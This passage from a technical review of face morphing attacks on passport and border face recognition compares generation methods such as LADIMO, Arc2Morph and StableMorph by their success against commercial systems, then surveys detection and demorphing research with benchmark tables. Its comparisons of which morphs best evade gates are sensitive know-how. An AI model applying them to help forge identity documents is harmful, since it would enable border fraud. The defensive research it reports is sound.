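The repeat test also shows why percentages from different papers are hard to compare. In its developers' own test, about 94% of MIPGAN's morphs fooled ArcFace at an FMR of 0.1%. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues got 73% with the same pairs of people, comparison photos and FMR, possibly because they used another version of ArcFace or arrived at a different threshold. This gap is larger than most of the differences between methods, so comparisons within a single study are safest.

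### Blending identity separately

Pixels and general latent codes mix a person's identity with everything else in the photo, so blending two photos also blends their differences in lighting and expression. Some newer image models, called identity-conditioned models, take identity as a separate input. A face embedding specifies whose face to produce, and other inputs or chance determine the pose, expression, lighting and background.

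This separation lets the method blend the two embeddings and leave everything else unblended, so the picture has one pose and one source of light. It also lets the blend take place in the space that recognition software uses to compare faces, where the halfway point is equally close to both people. The worst-case morph used to be a theoretical limit because nobody had a good way to turn its embedding back into a photo. Research on template inversion, which reconstructs faces from embeddings, has now produced such a method.

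The reconstruction is imperfect, and an embedding holds little information about hair, the outline of the head or expression. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that some of their morphs had rounder faces than either person, and some were smiling, which passport rules do not normally allow. A landmark morph can't differ as much from its two originals. A morph reconstructed from an embedding may therefore pass the software's check but look like a poor match to the official who compares it with the accomplice.

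LADIMO, published in 2024, blends two embeddings from the recognition network MagFace and uses a diffusion model to produce the photo. Grimmer and Busch tested it on FRGC with four recognition networks and three comparison photos per person, at an FMR of 0.1%. LADIMO's MAP stayed above 66% even on networks it had not used. It beat MIPGAN in every reported result, and the margin grew as the test required more successful attempts on more systems.

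The LADIMO result probably overstates how well the method works. MagFace was one of the four test systems, and the researchers had trained the model on the same FRGC portraits they used to make the morphs. A real applicant's photo would not be in the training data. Results also vary by chance, because generation starts from random noise. When the researchers made 100 morphs of one pair, the similarity scores on one network ranged from 0.2 to almost 0.6. The skin looked realistic, but up close there were small flaws around the eyes.

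### All the families on the same photos

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because they tested every family of morphing methods on the same pairs of people. They made about 2,500 FRGC morphs with each method and measured MMPMR at an FMR of 0.1%. They tested the open networks on digital files and the commercial product on morphs that had been printed and scanned, as many passport photos are.

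| Type of morph | ArcFace | ElasticFace | Commercial product, after print and scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark, whole image | 95.5% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Landmark, face only | 85.0% | 87.6% | 77.2% |
| GAN with identity feedback (MIPGAN) | 73.2% | 75.8% | 73.4% |
| Diffusion autoencoder (MorDIFF) | 74.8% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Blended embeddings, diffusion model | 84.7% | 72.2% | 91.4% |

Whole-image landmark morphs ranked first in all three tests, eleven years after the first demonstration of the attack. The embedding-based morphs came within three points of them on the commercial product, the most realistic test because the researchers had no access to its inner workings. But the embedding-based morphs did worse than MIPGAN on ElasticFace.

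The researchers also tried a simpler network for turning embeddings into faces. When the two open networks were tested on morphs made without them, they matched 83% and 94% of the simpler network's images to both people. But the images were low-resolution and blurred around the edges, and the researchers doubt they would get past a human examiner without further work. Fooling software and fooling people were largely separate achievements, and no method in the study was best at both.

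Morphs made with recognition software might fool other recognition software with faint patterns that no human can see, without being a real likeness. Printing and scanning would probably destroy such patterns. After being printed and scanned, the embedding-based morphs were only slightly less effective against ArcFace and were more effective than before against ElasticFace, an increase the researchers could not fully explain. They take this as a sign that the morphs contain real facial information about both people.

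### Arc2Morph and the landmark record

Arc2Morph, from February 2026, goes further in separating identity from the rest of the image. It blends the two identities in the format that a large face-generating model takes as input, and it sets pose and expression through a separate input so that the result meets passport photo rules. Di Domenico and colleagues included it in their test of three commercial products. The test used real faces from the FEI collection and computer-generated faces from the MONOT set.

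| Morphs | At least one product | At least two | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEI: Arc2Morph | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| FEI: strongest landmark method | 99.7% | 98.9% | 95.9% |
| MONOT: Arc2Morph | 97.6% | 86.5% | 63.6% |
| MONOT: same landmark method | 94.1% | 86.7% | 74.0% |

On real faces, Arc2Morph beat all seven landmark methods tested, but on generated faces two of them fooled all three products noticeably more often than it did. The researchers suggest that generated photos of one "person" vary more than real ones do, which makes any morph harder to match.

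Scores were much higher in a further test on MONOT, where 84.3% of the morphs fooled all three products on all ten attempts. Di Domenico and colleagues warn that this result is partly an artefact, because the face-generating model behind Arc2Morph also produced the ten comparison photos that stood in for gate images.

Their tests on two other sets are stronger evidence. One set had photos of 150 real people, and the other had photos of 60 people, including pictures from working automated gates, some at Lisbon and Athens airports. The tests used six recognition systems, three commercial and three open. In both tests Arc2Morph did better than the landmark methods and the other generative methods, including LADIMO. The paper's abstract calls its attack potential "comparable" to that of landmark morphs, which fits the full results better than the conclusion's claim that it is "noticeably higher"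 than that of every existing method.

The study also tests the argument that embeddings are the natural place to blend. It compared four variants, some of which blended the embeddings directly while others blended a richer representation that the image model derives from them. Each variant's average MAP was between 0.968 and 0.984 on real faces, with a wider spread of 0.82 to 0.89 on generated faces. With real photos, at least, having a code for identity appears to matter more than the exact stage at which the blending happens.

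### Morphs from large image models

Large image models learn from huge, varied collections of pictures, and users normally direct them with a written description. StableMorph, from November 2025, adapts such a model to the photos of two people, then guides it with their blended embeddings. The resulting image shows the whole head and shoulders, as a passport photo should, whereas many older methods produce only a tight crop of the face. The user can also change the lighting, background or eye colour without changing the identity.

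Kabbani and colleagues tested StableMorph on FRLL and FRGC with four open face recognition networks and three attempts per person, at an FMR of 0.1%. It fooled the networks about as well as the older methods did, though it was slightly weaker on FRLL and more consistent across networks on FRGC. Its main advantage was image quality. StableMorph scored 96.5 on a sharpness scale, compared with an average of 95.7 for genuine FRLL photos and between 20 and 75 for the five older methods. A passport office that rejects blurry or grainy uploads would therefore stop fewer of these morphs than older ones.

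The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Without the blended embeddings, the pictures showed almost no likeness to the two people and drifted towards an average face. This is good evidence that realism alone does not produce a morph and that much of the likeness comes from the identity input. Large models also make mistakes that older methods can't. Some StableMorph images had noise on the face, accessories that neither person wore, a hand in front of the face or the look of a painting, and some got the person's sex wrong.

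DCMorph (Chettaoui, Caldeira and colleagues, 2026) gives the model features from both faces throughout the removal of noise, and also blends the noise patterns from which the process starts. It had higher success rates than the existing methods in the comparison on four recognition systems and at two thresholds.

*MorphUNet* (Rizwan, Atito and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the information about the two people apart inside the model and combines it only after the network has processed each person separately. This is meant to stop the morph from resembling one person more than the other, the problem MIPGAN addressed by penalising unequal similarities. In tests on six recognition systems, 91.9% of the morphs on FEI and 88.6% on FRLL fooled at least three. Both figures were higher than those for StableMorph, MIPGAN and MorDIFF.

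Arc2Morph's 98.7% on FEI is not directly comparable with MorphUNet's 91.9%. Arc2Morph's morphs had to fool all three commercial products tested, while MorphUNet's had to fool any three of six systems, and the two sets of systems differed. None of the three methods MorphUNet was compared with was landmark-based, so its results show progress among generative morphs but do not show whether it would beat the best landmark morphs on the same photos.

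## Detecting a morph from the photo alone

A passport office that receives a photo by post or upload usually has no trustworthy second photo to compare it with, so it has to judge that photo alone. Software for single-image detection (S-MAD) searches the photo for traces of morphing. Better morphing methods have made this harder because they leave less of the ghosting seen in early landmark morphs and the streaks seen in early GAN morphs, which were the easiest traces to find.

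### Traces in the picture

Camera noise can help reveal a morph. Some pixels on a sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others, so a camera leaves the same faint pattern in every photo. Averaging two photos to make a morph weakens this pattern. If the noise in the two photos is unrelated and equally strong, the noise in the average is about 71% (1/√2) as strong. A morph generated by a neural network has no sensor pattern.

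Texture is another clue. One classic method compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, records which are brighter, and counts how often each of the 256 possible patterns occurs. Averaging faces makes the skin smoother than real skin, which changes the counts.

Software can also examine a photo's frequency content. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). According to *SelfMAD* (Ivanovska, Todorov and colleagues, 2025), GANs often leave regular geometric patterns in the resulting spectrum and diffusion models often leave unusual densities, even when the picture looks flawless.

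The eyes can also reveal a morph. In a photo of one person, the reflections of a lamp in the two eyes should be consistent with its position, and each iris should have a single outline. In a blend of two faces, the reflections may be inconsistent or an iris may have more than one outline.

Ivanovska and colleagues describe the early detectors built on noise, reflections and texture as promising, but say they performed poorly under new conditions. A retest in *R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) supports this. A detector based on the frequency pattern of camera noise had an EER between 29% and 32% on unfamiliar collections of faces, compared with 50% for guessing.

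Most newer detectors use a neural network that learns which clues to look for. This usually lowers the error rate but makes decisions harder to explain. Marić, Ivanovska and Štruc (2026), in *Exploring Multimodal Large Language Models for Morphing Attack Detection*, call many existing detectors "black boxes", which they consider a particular problem at borders.

### Classifiers that learn from known morphs

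The most common design is a classifier. Developers collect bona fide photos and morphs, label each one, and train a network until its scores separate the two groups. These detectors can be almost perfect on morphs like those in their training data.

Detection networks do much worse on morphs from unfamiliar generators, because training favours any difference between morphs and bona fide photos, including differences that have little to do with morphing in general. Suppose 95% of the morphs in a training set have double edges, but only 5% of the bona fide photos do. A network that reacts only to double edges has a 5% error rate on this set. If only 5% of a new generator's morphs have double edges, the network misses 95% of them.

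A network can also learn differences in camera, lighting or file compression that happen to separate morphs from genuine photos in the training data but not elsewhere. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Attack-Agnostic Features for Morphing Attack Detection* (2024) tested landmark, GAN and diffusion morphs and found that detectors built for one type generalise poorly to the others.

*SRL-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) reports results for a typical classifier, trained to label every pixel as well as the whole photo. Its EER was 2% on one set of landmark morphs, 21% on one set of GAN morphs and 11% on the diffusion morphs from MorDIFF.

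### Privacy and synthetic faces

More varied training morphs would help, but they are scarce. *Unsupervised Face Morphing Attack Detection via Self-paced Anomaly Detection* (2022) attributes the scarcity to the work of making morphs and to legal limits on using, sharing and re-using biometric data. It estimates that morph datasets are a hundred times smaller than face recognition datasets.

Many developers therefore train on synthetic faces. The most widely used set, SMDD, has 24,735 "bona fide" photos generated by a GAN and 14,995 landmark morphs made from such faces. *MADation* (Caldeira, Ozgur and colleagues, 2025) uses it partly because it contains no photos of real people.

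Ramachandra used only real faces, arguing that synthetic ones have artefacts and regularities that could bias a test. Another drawback of SMDD is that its genuine photos also come from a GAN, so a detector trained on it cannot learn to treat GAN traces as a sign of morphing. This may be one reason some detectors trained on SMDD do badly on GAN morphs.

### Learning only what genuine photos look like

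One-class detectors train only on bona fide photos and flag anything that deviates from them, so the shortage of morphs for training doesn't limit them. In principle they can detect morphs from any generator, including future ones, but an early attempt was wrong about half the time on unknown morphs. Ivanovska and colleagues note that these detectors often flag bona fide photos if the training set was not varied enough.

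Several one-class detectors compress a photo, rebuild it, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of morphing. Paulo and colleagues point out that this can fail because morphs can be easier to rebuild than genuine photos. Their detector, SRL-MAD (March 2026), scores each photo without using the reconstruction error.

SRL-MAD starts with the Fourier transform, which splits a photo into waves of different frequencies. In natural photos, the waves weaken predictably as the frequency rises, so the software fits this trend for each photo and subtracts it. For example, if the trend predicts strengths of 6.0, 5.0 and 4.0 at a low, a middle and a high frequency, and the photo has 6.0, 5.1 and 4.6, the subtraction leaves 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The 0.6 at the high frequency shows that the photo's fine detail is unusual.

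The software then divides the remaining values into rings, each covering a narrow range of frequencies. Older methods averaged each ring, which hid patterns that run in only one direction, such as a grid. SRL-MAD learns how much weight to give each position in a ring. It combines the rings into three numbers, for low, middle and high frequencies, and a small network reduces these to a single score.

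Paulo and colleagues trained SRL-MAD on the unmorphed images in SMDD and tested it on nine sets of morphs made from real faces, where its equal error rate (EER) averaged 4.8%. The EER was 0% on the diffusion morphs from MorDIFF, but 13% on one set of GAN morphs and 16% on one set of landmark morphs. With the threshold set to miss 5% of morphs, the detector flagged an average of 9% of genuine photos. Two earlier one-class detectors had average EERs of 14% and 24% on the same sets.

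### Training on simulated traces

SelfMAD, from 2025, falls between the two approaches. Like a classifier, it learns to separate two groups of photos, but it trains without real morphs. Instead, the software alters bona fide photos to imitate typical traces of morphing.

The training software first varies the colour, brightness and sharpness of a photo but still labels it bona fide, so the network learns to ignore ordinary differences in quality. The software then blends the photo with a slightly shifted or stretched copy of itself, which imitates the misaligned features of a landmark morph without involving a second person. It also adds grids, stripes and similar patterns to the frequency spectrum to imitate the traces of generative models. The network learns to tell these imitation morphs from the bona fide photos.

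Ivanovska and colleagues reported that SelfMAD cut the EER by more than 64% compared with the best detector trained without morphs. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that SelfMAD's average error (the mean of the missed-morph and false-alarm rates) was 6.5% on the face collections it had trained on and 12.9% on others. In Ramachandra's tests, its EER was between 28% and 38%.

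The results depend heavily on the generator. Fischinger, Hasenbalg and colleagues (2026), in *Media Intelligence Platform*, tested SelfMAD and its successor SelfMAD++, which adds a large pretrained model, on six morphing methods. They also tested their own detector, a face recognition network retrained on a varied set of morphs. The figures are EERs:

| Morphing method | SelfMAD | SelfMAD++ | Fischinger and colleagues |
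| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion, first method | 51% | 48% | 4% |
| Diffusion, second method | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| GAN with identity feedback (MIPGAN) | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| GAN, simpler method | 73% | 47% | 4% |
| Landmark | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Sixth method | 53% | 14% | 2% |
| Average | 31% | 23% | 4% |

An EER of 73% is worse than guessing and means that SelfMAD usually scored this GAN's morphs as more genuine than real photos, perhaps because their clean surfaces have fewer irregularities than a real face. Simulated traces therefore help only if they resemble those the generator leaves. Fischinger and colleagues' detector performs far more evenly across the six methods, but they do not state whether those methods also produced some of its training morphs.

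### Adapting models that learned from captions

A foundation model is a large network, trained on a huge and general collection of data, that developers can adapt to particular tasks. The usual choice for morph detection is CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions. Its training data is far more varied than any collection of morphs, so its features might carry over better to new conditions.

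MADation adapts CLIP with a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Retraining the whole model on a small set of morphs would risk overfitting, so LoRA freezes the original weights W and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers adjusted in training, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million numbers. With an inner width of 8, B and A add only 16,384 adjustable numbers, or 1.6% of the size of W. MADation trains B and A together with a final layer that classifies the photo.

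Caldeira and colleagues trained MADation, which adapts CLIP to detect morphs, on the SMDD dataset. In tests of the larger of its two versions, adaptation lowered the average equal error rate by 8 percentage points compared with using CLIP's features unchanged. The same network trained from scratch did 17 points worse than MADation, so CLIP's general training helped.

R-FLoRA, from April 2026, adds a direct measure of fine detail. It applies a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness, then calculates the mean, variation and energy of the response in each small square of the photo. The averages of these values control how strongly the LoRA correction acts on that photo. When Ramachandra removed the filter, the EER rose from 5% to 16%, so most of the gain came from fine detail, which is an old type of clue.

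Ramachandra trained R-FLoRA on morphs made from one of two research collections, FRGC or FERET, and used the other for tuning. The tests used FRLL and a fourth collection of studio photos, MS40. The figures are average EERs over seven types of morph, three of them made with diffusion models:

| Detector | Trained on FERET, tested on FRLL | Trained on FERET, tested on MS40 | Trained on FRGC, tested on FRLL | Trained on FRGC, tested on MS40 |
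| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-FLoRA | 7% | 15% | 4% | 20% |
| Best of nine other detectors | 13% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| MADation | 50% | 39% | 31% | 28% |

R-FLoRA had the lowest EER in every column, but its lead in the last one is within the margin of error. At that setting, an operator willing to miss 5% of morphs would have to flag 40% of genuine photos. Training and testing used the same seven morphing methods, so the test measured how well R-FLoRA handles new faces and cameras, but not new morphing methods.

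In *XSA-MAD* (August 2026), Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues also used the half of CLIP that processes text. They had a chatbot write 40 descriptions of genuine photos and 40 of morphs, covering identity, facial geometry, texture and consistency. They first adapted the text half until the two groups of descriptions lay far apart, and took the centre of each group as a reference point. They then adapted the image half so that genuine photos landed near one point and morphs near the other.

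The training data was SMDD, which contains only landmark morphs, so the GAN and diffusion morphs in the test came from unfamiliar generators. Jin and colleagues compared the EERs with published figures for the smaller version of MADation:

| Test morphs | MADation | XSA-MAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark, set A | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Landmark, set B | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| Landmark, set C | 10.8% | 13.3% |
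| MIPGAN, first version | 33.4% | 3.5% |
| MIPGAN, second version | 22.2% | 2.9% |
| MorDIFF (diffusion) | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Average | 11.9% | 6.1% |

The 2.9% on one set of GAN morphs is an advance in detecting morphs from an unfamiliar generator, but MADation did better on the other types, including diffusion morphs. Jin and colleagues consider the weaker results on landmark morphs a trade-off, because the descriptions direct the detector towards contradictions in the face and away from small blending flaws. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, XSA-MAD missed 8% of the second set of MIPGAN morphs but 61% of landmark set C.

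Published figures for the same detector can differ widely. *FD-MAD* (January 2026), by Paulo and colleagues, reports an equal error rate of 1.1% for MADation on MorDIFF, while their March paper reports 24%. The papers may have used different versions of MADation, but the gap is larger than most differences between rival detectors.

### New faces are not new generators

The broadest test of foundation models, by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues in August 2026, adapted 30 of them with LoRA. The team trained each on morphs made from FRGC or from FFHQ, a collection of varied web photos, then tested it on both of these and on FRLL and FERET:

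| Detector | Average error on the collection used in training | Average error on other collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SelfMAD | 6.5% | 12.9% |
| MADation, larger version | 0.2% | 19.2% |
| Best adapted foundation model (CLIP) | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The best adapted model had much the same design as MADation, so the details of training apparently matter as much as the choice of model. The best model's average error over all four collections was 1.1% after training on the web photos and 6.3% after training on FRGC's more uniform photos.

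Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues caution that these results do not show robustness to unseen morphing methods, because they tested on a different collection of faces but largely the same morph generators. The public test photos may also have been in the original training data of some foundation models.

The choice of test morphs can greatly affect the measured error of SelfMAD++. Paulo and colleagues list an average EER of 1% for it on FERET, FRLL and MorDIFF morphs, while Fischinger and colleagues measured 23% on morphs from their six methods. Different faces and image processing may explain part of the gap, but the errors in the second test were concentrated on particular generators.

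The most popular test set, FRLL, is also very small. SRL-MAD, R-FLoRA and XSA-MAD were tested on FRLL and morphs made from it, but the usual test version has only 204 bona fide photos, so each false alarm adds half a percentage point to the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags none of them could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, five times the 0.3% at which NIST ranks detectors. An EER of 0% on such a set is weak evidence that a detector would suit a passport office.

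Foundation models have improved detection on new faces and, in XSA-MAD's case, on some unfamiliar GAN morphs. Nobody has yet shown that one detector stays accurate across many unseen generators. Testing that would require morphs from methods the developers never used in training or tuning.

General chatbots do not reliably detect morphs either. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested 16 open models that accept images. The best had an average error of 19%, and several were close to guessing. The models were fairly small, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial ones. When the team retrained one of them on questions and answers about morphs, its average error fell to 2.9%. The retrained model can also generate explanations for its results, which could help with the "black box" problem, but the researchers did not check whether the explanations were correct.

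### After printing, scanning and compression

Most of these results come from digital files that were never printed and scanned, but many applicants still submit a printed photo. Scanning a print records the image again with a different sensor. Printing and scanning each blur fine detail and add their own texture to both genuine photos and morphs, so the two groups become more similar.

*Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection Using Deep Representations from Vision Transformer* (2025) measured the loss for eight detectors on one type of landmark morph. The table shows the EERs of four of them:

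| Detector | Digital | Printed and scanned | Printed, scanned and compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features from pretrained networks | 0.2% | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Texture features | 6.2% | 33.9% | 35.6% |
| The paper's own detector | 5.2% | 15.0% | 12.7% |
| Features from several network layers | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Seven of the eight detectors had an EER of about 15% or more after printing and scanning, including five that had been almost perfect on digital files. The detector in the last row was the exception, so the loss is not inevitable, at least for this type of morph. Compression after scanning lowered the error of six detectors, possibly because it removed some of the scanner noise.

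Compression alone did less harm in Ramachandra's test. R-FLoRA's equal error rate on the FRLL dataset was 4% on the original files, 5% after moderate compression and 13% after the heaviest. The model was trained with simulated compression, which probably helped.

Ramachandra did not test printed photos, because producing them in large numbers is slow and costly and many countries now accept only digital files. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also tested only digital images. The results for R-FLoRA and the best adapted foundation model are therefore weak evidence of how well they would detect morphs at offices that scan prints.

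## Detecting a morph with a second, trusted photo

Differential detection (D-MAD) compares the suspect photo with a trusted photo of the person presenting it. A border gate always has a trusted photo because its camera takes one of the traveller, and a passport office may have one that its staff took or one from the applicant's previous passport. With this second photo, the software can check whose face is in the suspect photo as well as how the photo looks. Printing, scanning and compression can remove the traces of blending, but they leave the face recognisable, and even a flawless morph contains some of another person's features. *MADPromptS* (2025) attributes the generally higher accuracy of differential detectors to the extra information from the second photo.

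The photo in a previous passport may also be a morph if the applicant supplied it, so it can't always be trusted as the second photo. In May 2026, Busch reported that a field test was under way with the UK Home Office, involving a remote service that checks the photos applicants upload and can include a differential check.

### Two embeddings and their difference

*Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) set out what became the standard design. The software crops and aligns the face in both photos, and a recognition network such as ArcFace turns each into an embedding of 512 numbers. The software then subtracts one embedding from the other and passes the 512 differences to a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell morphs from bona fide photos.

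Subtracting one photo's embedding from the other's keeps information that a similarity score discards. For two embeddings of length 1 that lie θ degrees apart, the difference has length 2 sin(θ/2), so its length gives the same information as the angle, but its direction adds more. In an invented embedding with three numbers, suppose the first tends to change as people age and the second when somebody blends in another face. The differences (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) both have a length of 0.68, which corresponds to an angle of 40 degrees. A gate would give the two pairs of photos the same score, but a classifier could learn that the first is probably ageing and the second probably a morph.

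The classifier in this design is a support vector machine. It compares a new difference d with selected training examples dᵢ and weights each example by its closeness:

weight = exp(−γ‖d − dᵢ‖²)

Suppose one training example is an aged but genuine pair with the difference (0.6, 0, 0.3), and γ is 5. Its weight is 0.95 for the first of the two differences above and 0.05 for the second, so it pulls the first towards "bona fide" but has little effect on the second. The design therefore depends heavily on its training pairs. *Face Re-morphing* compiles benchmark results in which the design had an EER of 0.1% on AMSL, a set of evenly blended landmark morphs made from the FRLL studio photos, and 12.8% on the harder FEI Morph set.

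### Ordinary face recognition as the yardstick

Differential detection and face recognition are both used to determine whether two photos show the same person. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2026) argue in *Find the Differences* that the two tasks are in principle very similar, and support this by comparing a recognition system with two differential detectors. They blame the vulnerability of recognition systems on the decision thresholds now in use.

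Results from the University of Twente support the point. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers (2026), in *SFDemorpher*, used the plain similarity score of AdaFace, an open recognition network, as a morph detector and compared it with purpose-built ones. Among these was ACIdA, which Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection*. The live photo always showed the second user, as it would at a gate, and the figures are EERs:

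| Detector | FRLL morphs (102 people) | HNU-FM morphs (63 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain similarity score | 0.08% | 0.74% |
| Two older differential detectors | 7.8% and 10.3% | 4.9% and 6.0% |
| ACIdA | 0.98% | 2.07% |
| First demorphing method | 0.08% | 0.78% |
| SFDemorpher | 0.08% | 0.27% |

Three purpose-built morph detectors did worse than the similarity score that any gate already calculates. Gates still accept morphs because their match threshold is much lower than the one needed to detect morphs. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers set the match threshold at 0.331, which gave a false match rate of 0.01%. One set of landmark morphs from FRLL scored 0.51 on average against the second user's live photo, so most of them presumably matched. Bona fide photos scored 0.90 on average, so a second, stricter threshold could be set between the two groups.

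In FRLL, the document photo and the "live" photo are studio portraits of the same person, one neutral and one smiling. Real travellers' passport photos are older and their gate photos are lower in quality, so genuine scores fall towards those of the morphs. The best test of a differential detector is therefore whether it still beats the plain similarity score on difficult photos.

### Subtracting the live face

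Demorphing tries to recover the hidden second face. If a pixel in a morph M is a mixture of the traveller's pixel C and another person's pixel A, where α is the traveller's share, then M = (1 − α)A + αC, and rearranging gives

A = (M − αC) / (1 − α)

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, who had demonstrated the attack in 2014, started this line of research. *Face Re-morphing* describes their method as removing the live person's component from the document photo. The software first aligns the facial features in the two photos. If a morph equally blends a brightness of 100 from the live person with 180 from the other person, the result is 140. Subtracting the live photo with a share of 0.5 and rescaling the remainder recovers the 180. The detector doesn't know the share, but even a guess of 0.3 gives about 157, which is closer to the other person's value than the morph's 140.

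With a bona fide photo, the subtraction should change little. If a value is 100 in the document photo and 104 in the live photo, a share of 0.3 gives 98 and a share of 0.5 gives 96. A larger share exaggerates harmless differences more, which is a reason to keep it small. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers used the recommended share of 0.3 when they tested this method.

After the subtraction, recognition software compares the result with the live photo. A high similarity score means the result still looks like the live person and the document is probably genuine, while a low score suggests that the document photo also contained someone else's face. *Face Morphing Attack Detection Using Similarity Score Patterns* (Hoang, Islam and Ahn, 2025) describes software that demorphs each photo at several strengths instead of guessing a single share to subtract. A classifier then judges how the similarity score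 changes from one strength to the next.

### SFDemorpher and the genuine photos

Most documents at a border are genuine, but many demorphing studies since the first have assumed that every input is a morph. Networks trained only on morphs learn to remove the live person's features from every document photo, including genuine ones. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers tested two versions of StyleDemorpher, an earlier network of this kind. On the FRLL dataset, the average similarity score between genuine photos and the live person fell from 0.90 to about 0.65 after processing.

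SFDemorpher, published in March 2026, trains its network on two alternating tasks. Given a morph and a live photo of the second user, the network has to produce the accomplice's face. Given a bona fide document photo and a live photo of the same person, it has to return the document photo unchanged. The first task includes a penalty for any remaining likeness to the second user. The network works on compressed versions of the photos, as generative morphing does, but it also keeps a much larger feature map for each photo, because the compressed version alone loses details of identity.

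About 80% of the training data consists of computer-generated people. The synthetic set has 14,889 of them, each with a passport-style photo and a matching live capture. Such pairs are scarce for real people. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers tested the network on three collections of real faces that were not in the training data, and on 13 morphing methods, only one of which it had trained on.

The landmark morphs that had scored 0.51 with the second user scored 0.09 after demorphing, while the score for bona fide photos fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. The gap between the groups roughly doubled, so the exact choice of threshold matters less. On FRLL this brought no measurable gain, since the plain score had already separated the groups almost perfectly. On HNU-FM, where expressions vary and objects cover parts of some live faces, the EER fell from 0.74% to 0.27%. With the threshold set to miss 1% of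 morphs, SFDemorpher flagged 0.1% of bona fide pairs, compared with 0.5% for the plain score.

Demorphing also gives an officer a picture of the suspected other person, which most detectors can't do. NIST has a separate test track for demorphing software.

### Two faces from one photo

Without a trusted photo, demorphing is much harder. Many different pairs of faces could produce the same morph, and a network can even return the morph twice, a useless solution that an early one produced. In *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shukla and Ross (2026) show the morph to a chatbot that accepts images. They use the numbers from one of its middle layers, instead of its written answer, to guide a diffusion model that generates both faces together.

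They trained the model on 15,000 landmark morphs of synthetic faces and tested it on six sets made from FRLL. At a false match rate of 0.1%, 95% to 99% of the reconstructed faces matched the right person on four landmark sets and on the diffusion morphs from MorDIFF. On morphs from a simple GAN, only 5% to 9% matched, depending on the recognition network.

That failure matters less than it seems, because the GAN morphs hardly resembled either person in them. Their average similarity to each person was about 0.2, compared with 0.44 to 0.63 for the other sets, so there was little identity to recover, and they would also have been poor at fooling a gate. A more serious gap is that all the test photos were morphs. The results show how well the method can identify the people behind a known morph, which would help an investigator, but not how it would handle a genuine photo.

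Shukla and Ross's method was much less accurate when they gave the diffusion model the chatbot's answers as text instead of its internal numbers. With the better of two chatbots, accuracy at an FMR of 0.1% fell by 39 to 59 percentage points on the landmark and diffusion sets they tested. A general instruction to describe the image worked slightly better than one to look for morphing.

### Morphing the photo again

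*Face Re-morphing*, from August 2026, does the reverse of demorphing. The software blends the document photo with the live photo, then measures how much closer to the live person the result is than the document was:

Δs = (similarity of blend and live photo) − (similarity of document and live photo)

If the document photo is bona fide, both photos show the same person, and blending them should change the similarity score little. If it is a morph, the blend adds more of the live person, so the score rises more. Suppose a morph's embedding lies 45 degrees from the live one. An ideal blend lies at 22.5 degrees, so the similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.92, an increase (Δs) of 0.22. For a bona fide photo at 20 degrees, the similarity rises from 0.94 to 0.98, and Δs is 0.05.

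With perfect blends, this would add nothing to the plain score. Δs would equal cos(θ/2) − cos θ, which depends only on the angle θ and rises steadily with it over the angles that matter. A genuine photo at 45 degrees would get the same 0.22 as the morph. Any advantage has to come from the way real blends depart from the ideal one, and the experiments fit that. The figures are EERs, averaged over four recognition networks and counting live photos of both people:

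| Score | FRLL morphs | FEI Morph, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain similarity | 0.43% | 11% |
| Re-morphing by averaging pixels | 0.10% | 8.6% |
| Re-morphing with a diffusion model | 0.70% | 7.2% |
| Re-morphing with a GAN | 6.8% | 17% |

The idea helps with some blending methods and hurts with others. The researchers suspect that the GAN's blends drift away from both people's identities, so the score doesn't rise as expected. The FRLL figures rest on 102 bona fide comparisons, too few to distinguish one excellent method from another. The method needs no training morphs, which avoids the shortage of data, but the researchers tested it only on digital images and left printing and scanning for later.

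### Foundation models against the 2020 design

*DifFoundMAD* (Gonzalez-Soler, Dörsch and colleagues, 2026) keeps the differential design of 2020 but replaces the face recognition network with a foundation model. It adjusts a small part of that model for morph detection and balances the influence of morphs and bona fide photos during training. It reports cutting the error rate at a strict security setting from 6.16%, the best earlier result, to 2.17%.

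The older design looks better with a newer recognition network. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a version that passes the differences between MagFace embeddings to a support vector machine. In a standard test that trains on one face collection and tests on another, Wizwand's *Differential Morphing Attack Detection on FRGC to FERET cross-database* lists an EER of 1.60% for this version and 1.69% for DifFoundMAD, a negligible difference.

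On morphs from StableMorph, the method built on a large image model, the old design won clearly. The EERs come from Wizwand's *Differential Face Morphing Attack Detection on FERET StableMorph morphs (test)* and Wizwand's *Differential Face Morphing Attack Detection on FRGC StableMorph morphs (test)*:

| Face collection | Training morphs | DifFoundMAD | MagFace and classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
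| FERET | Landmark | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| FERET | Diffusion | 29.3% | 1.1% |
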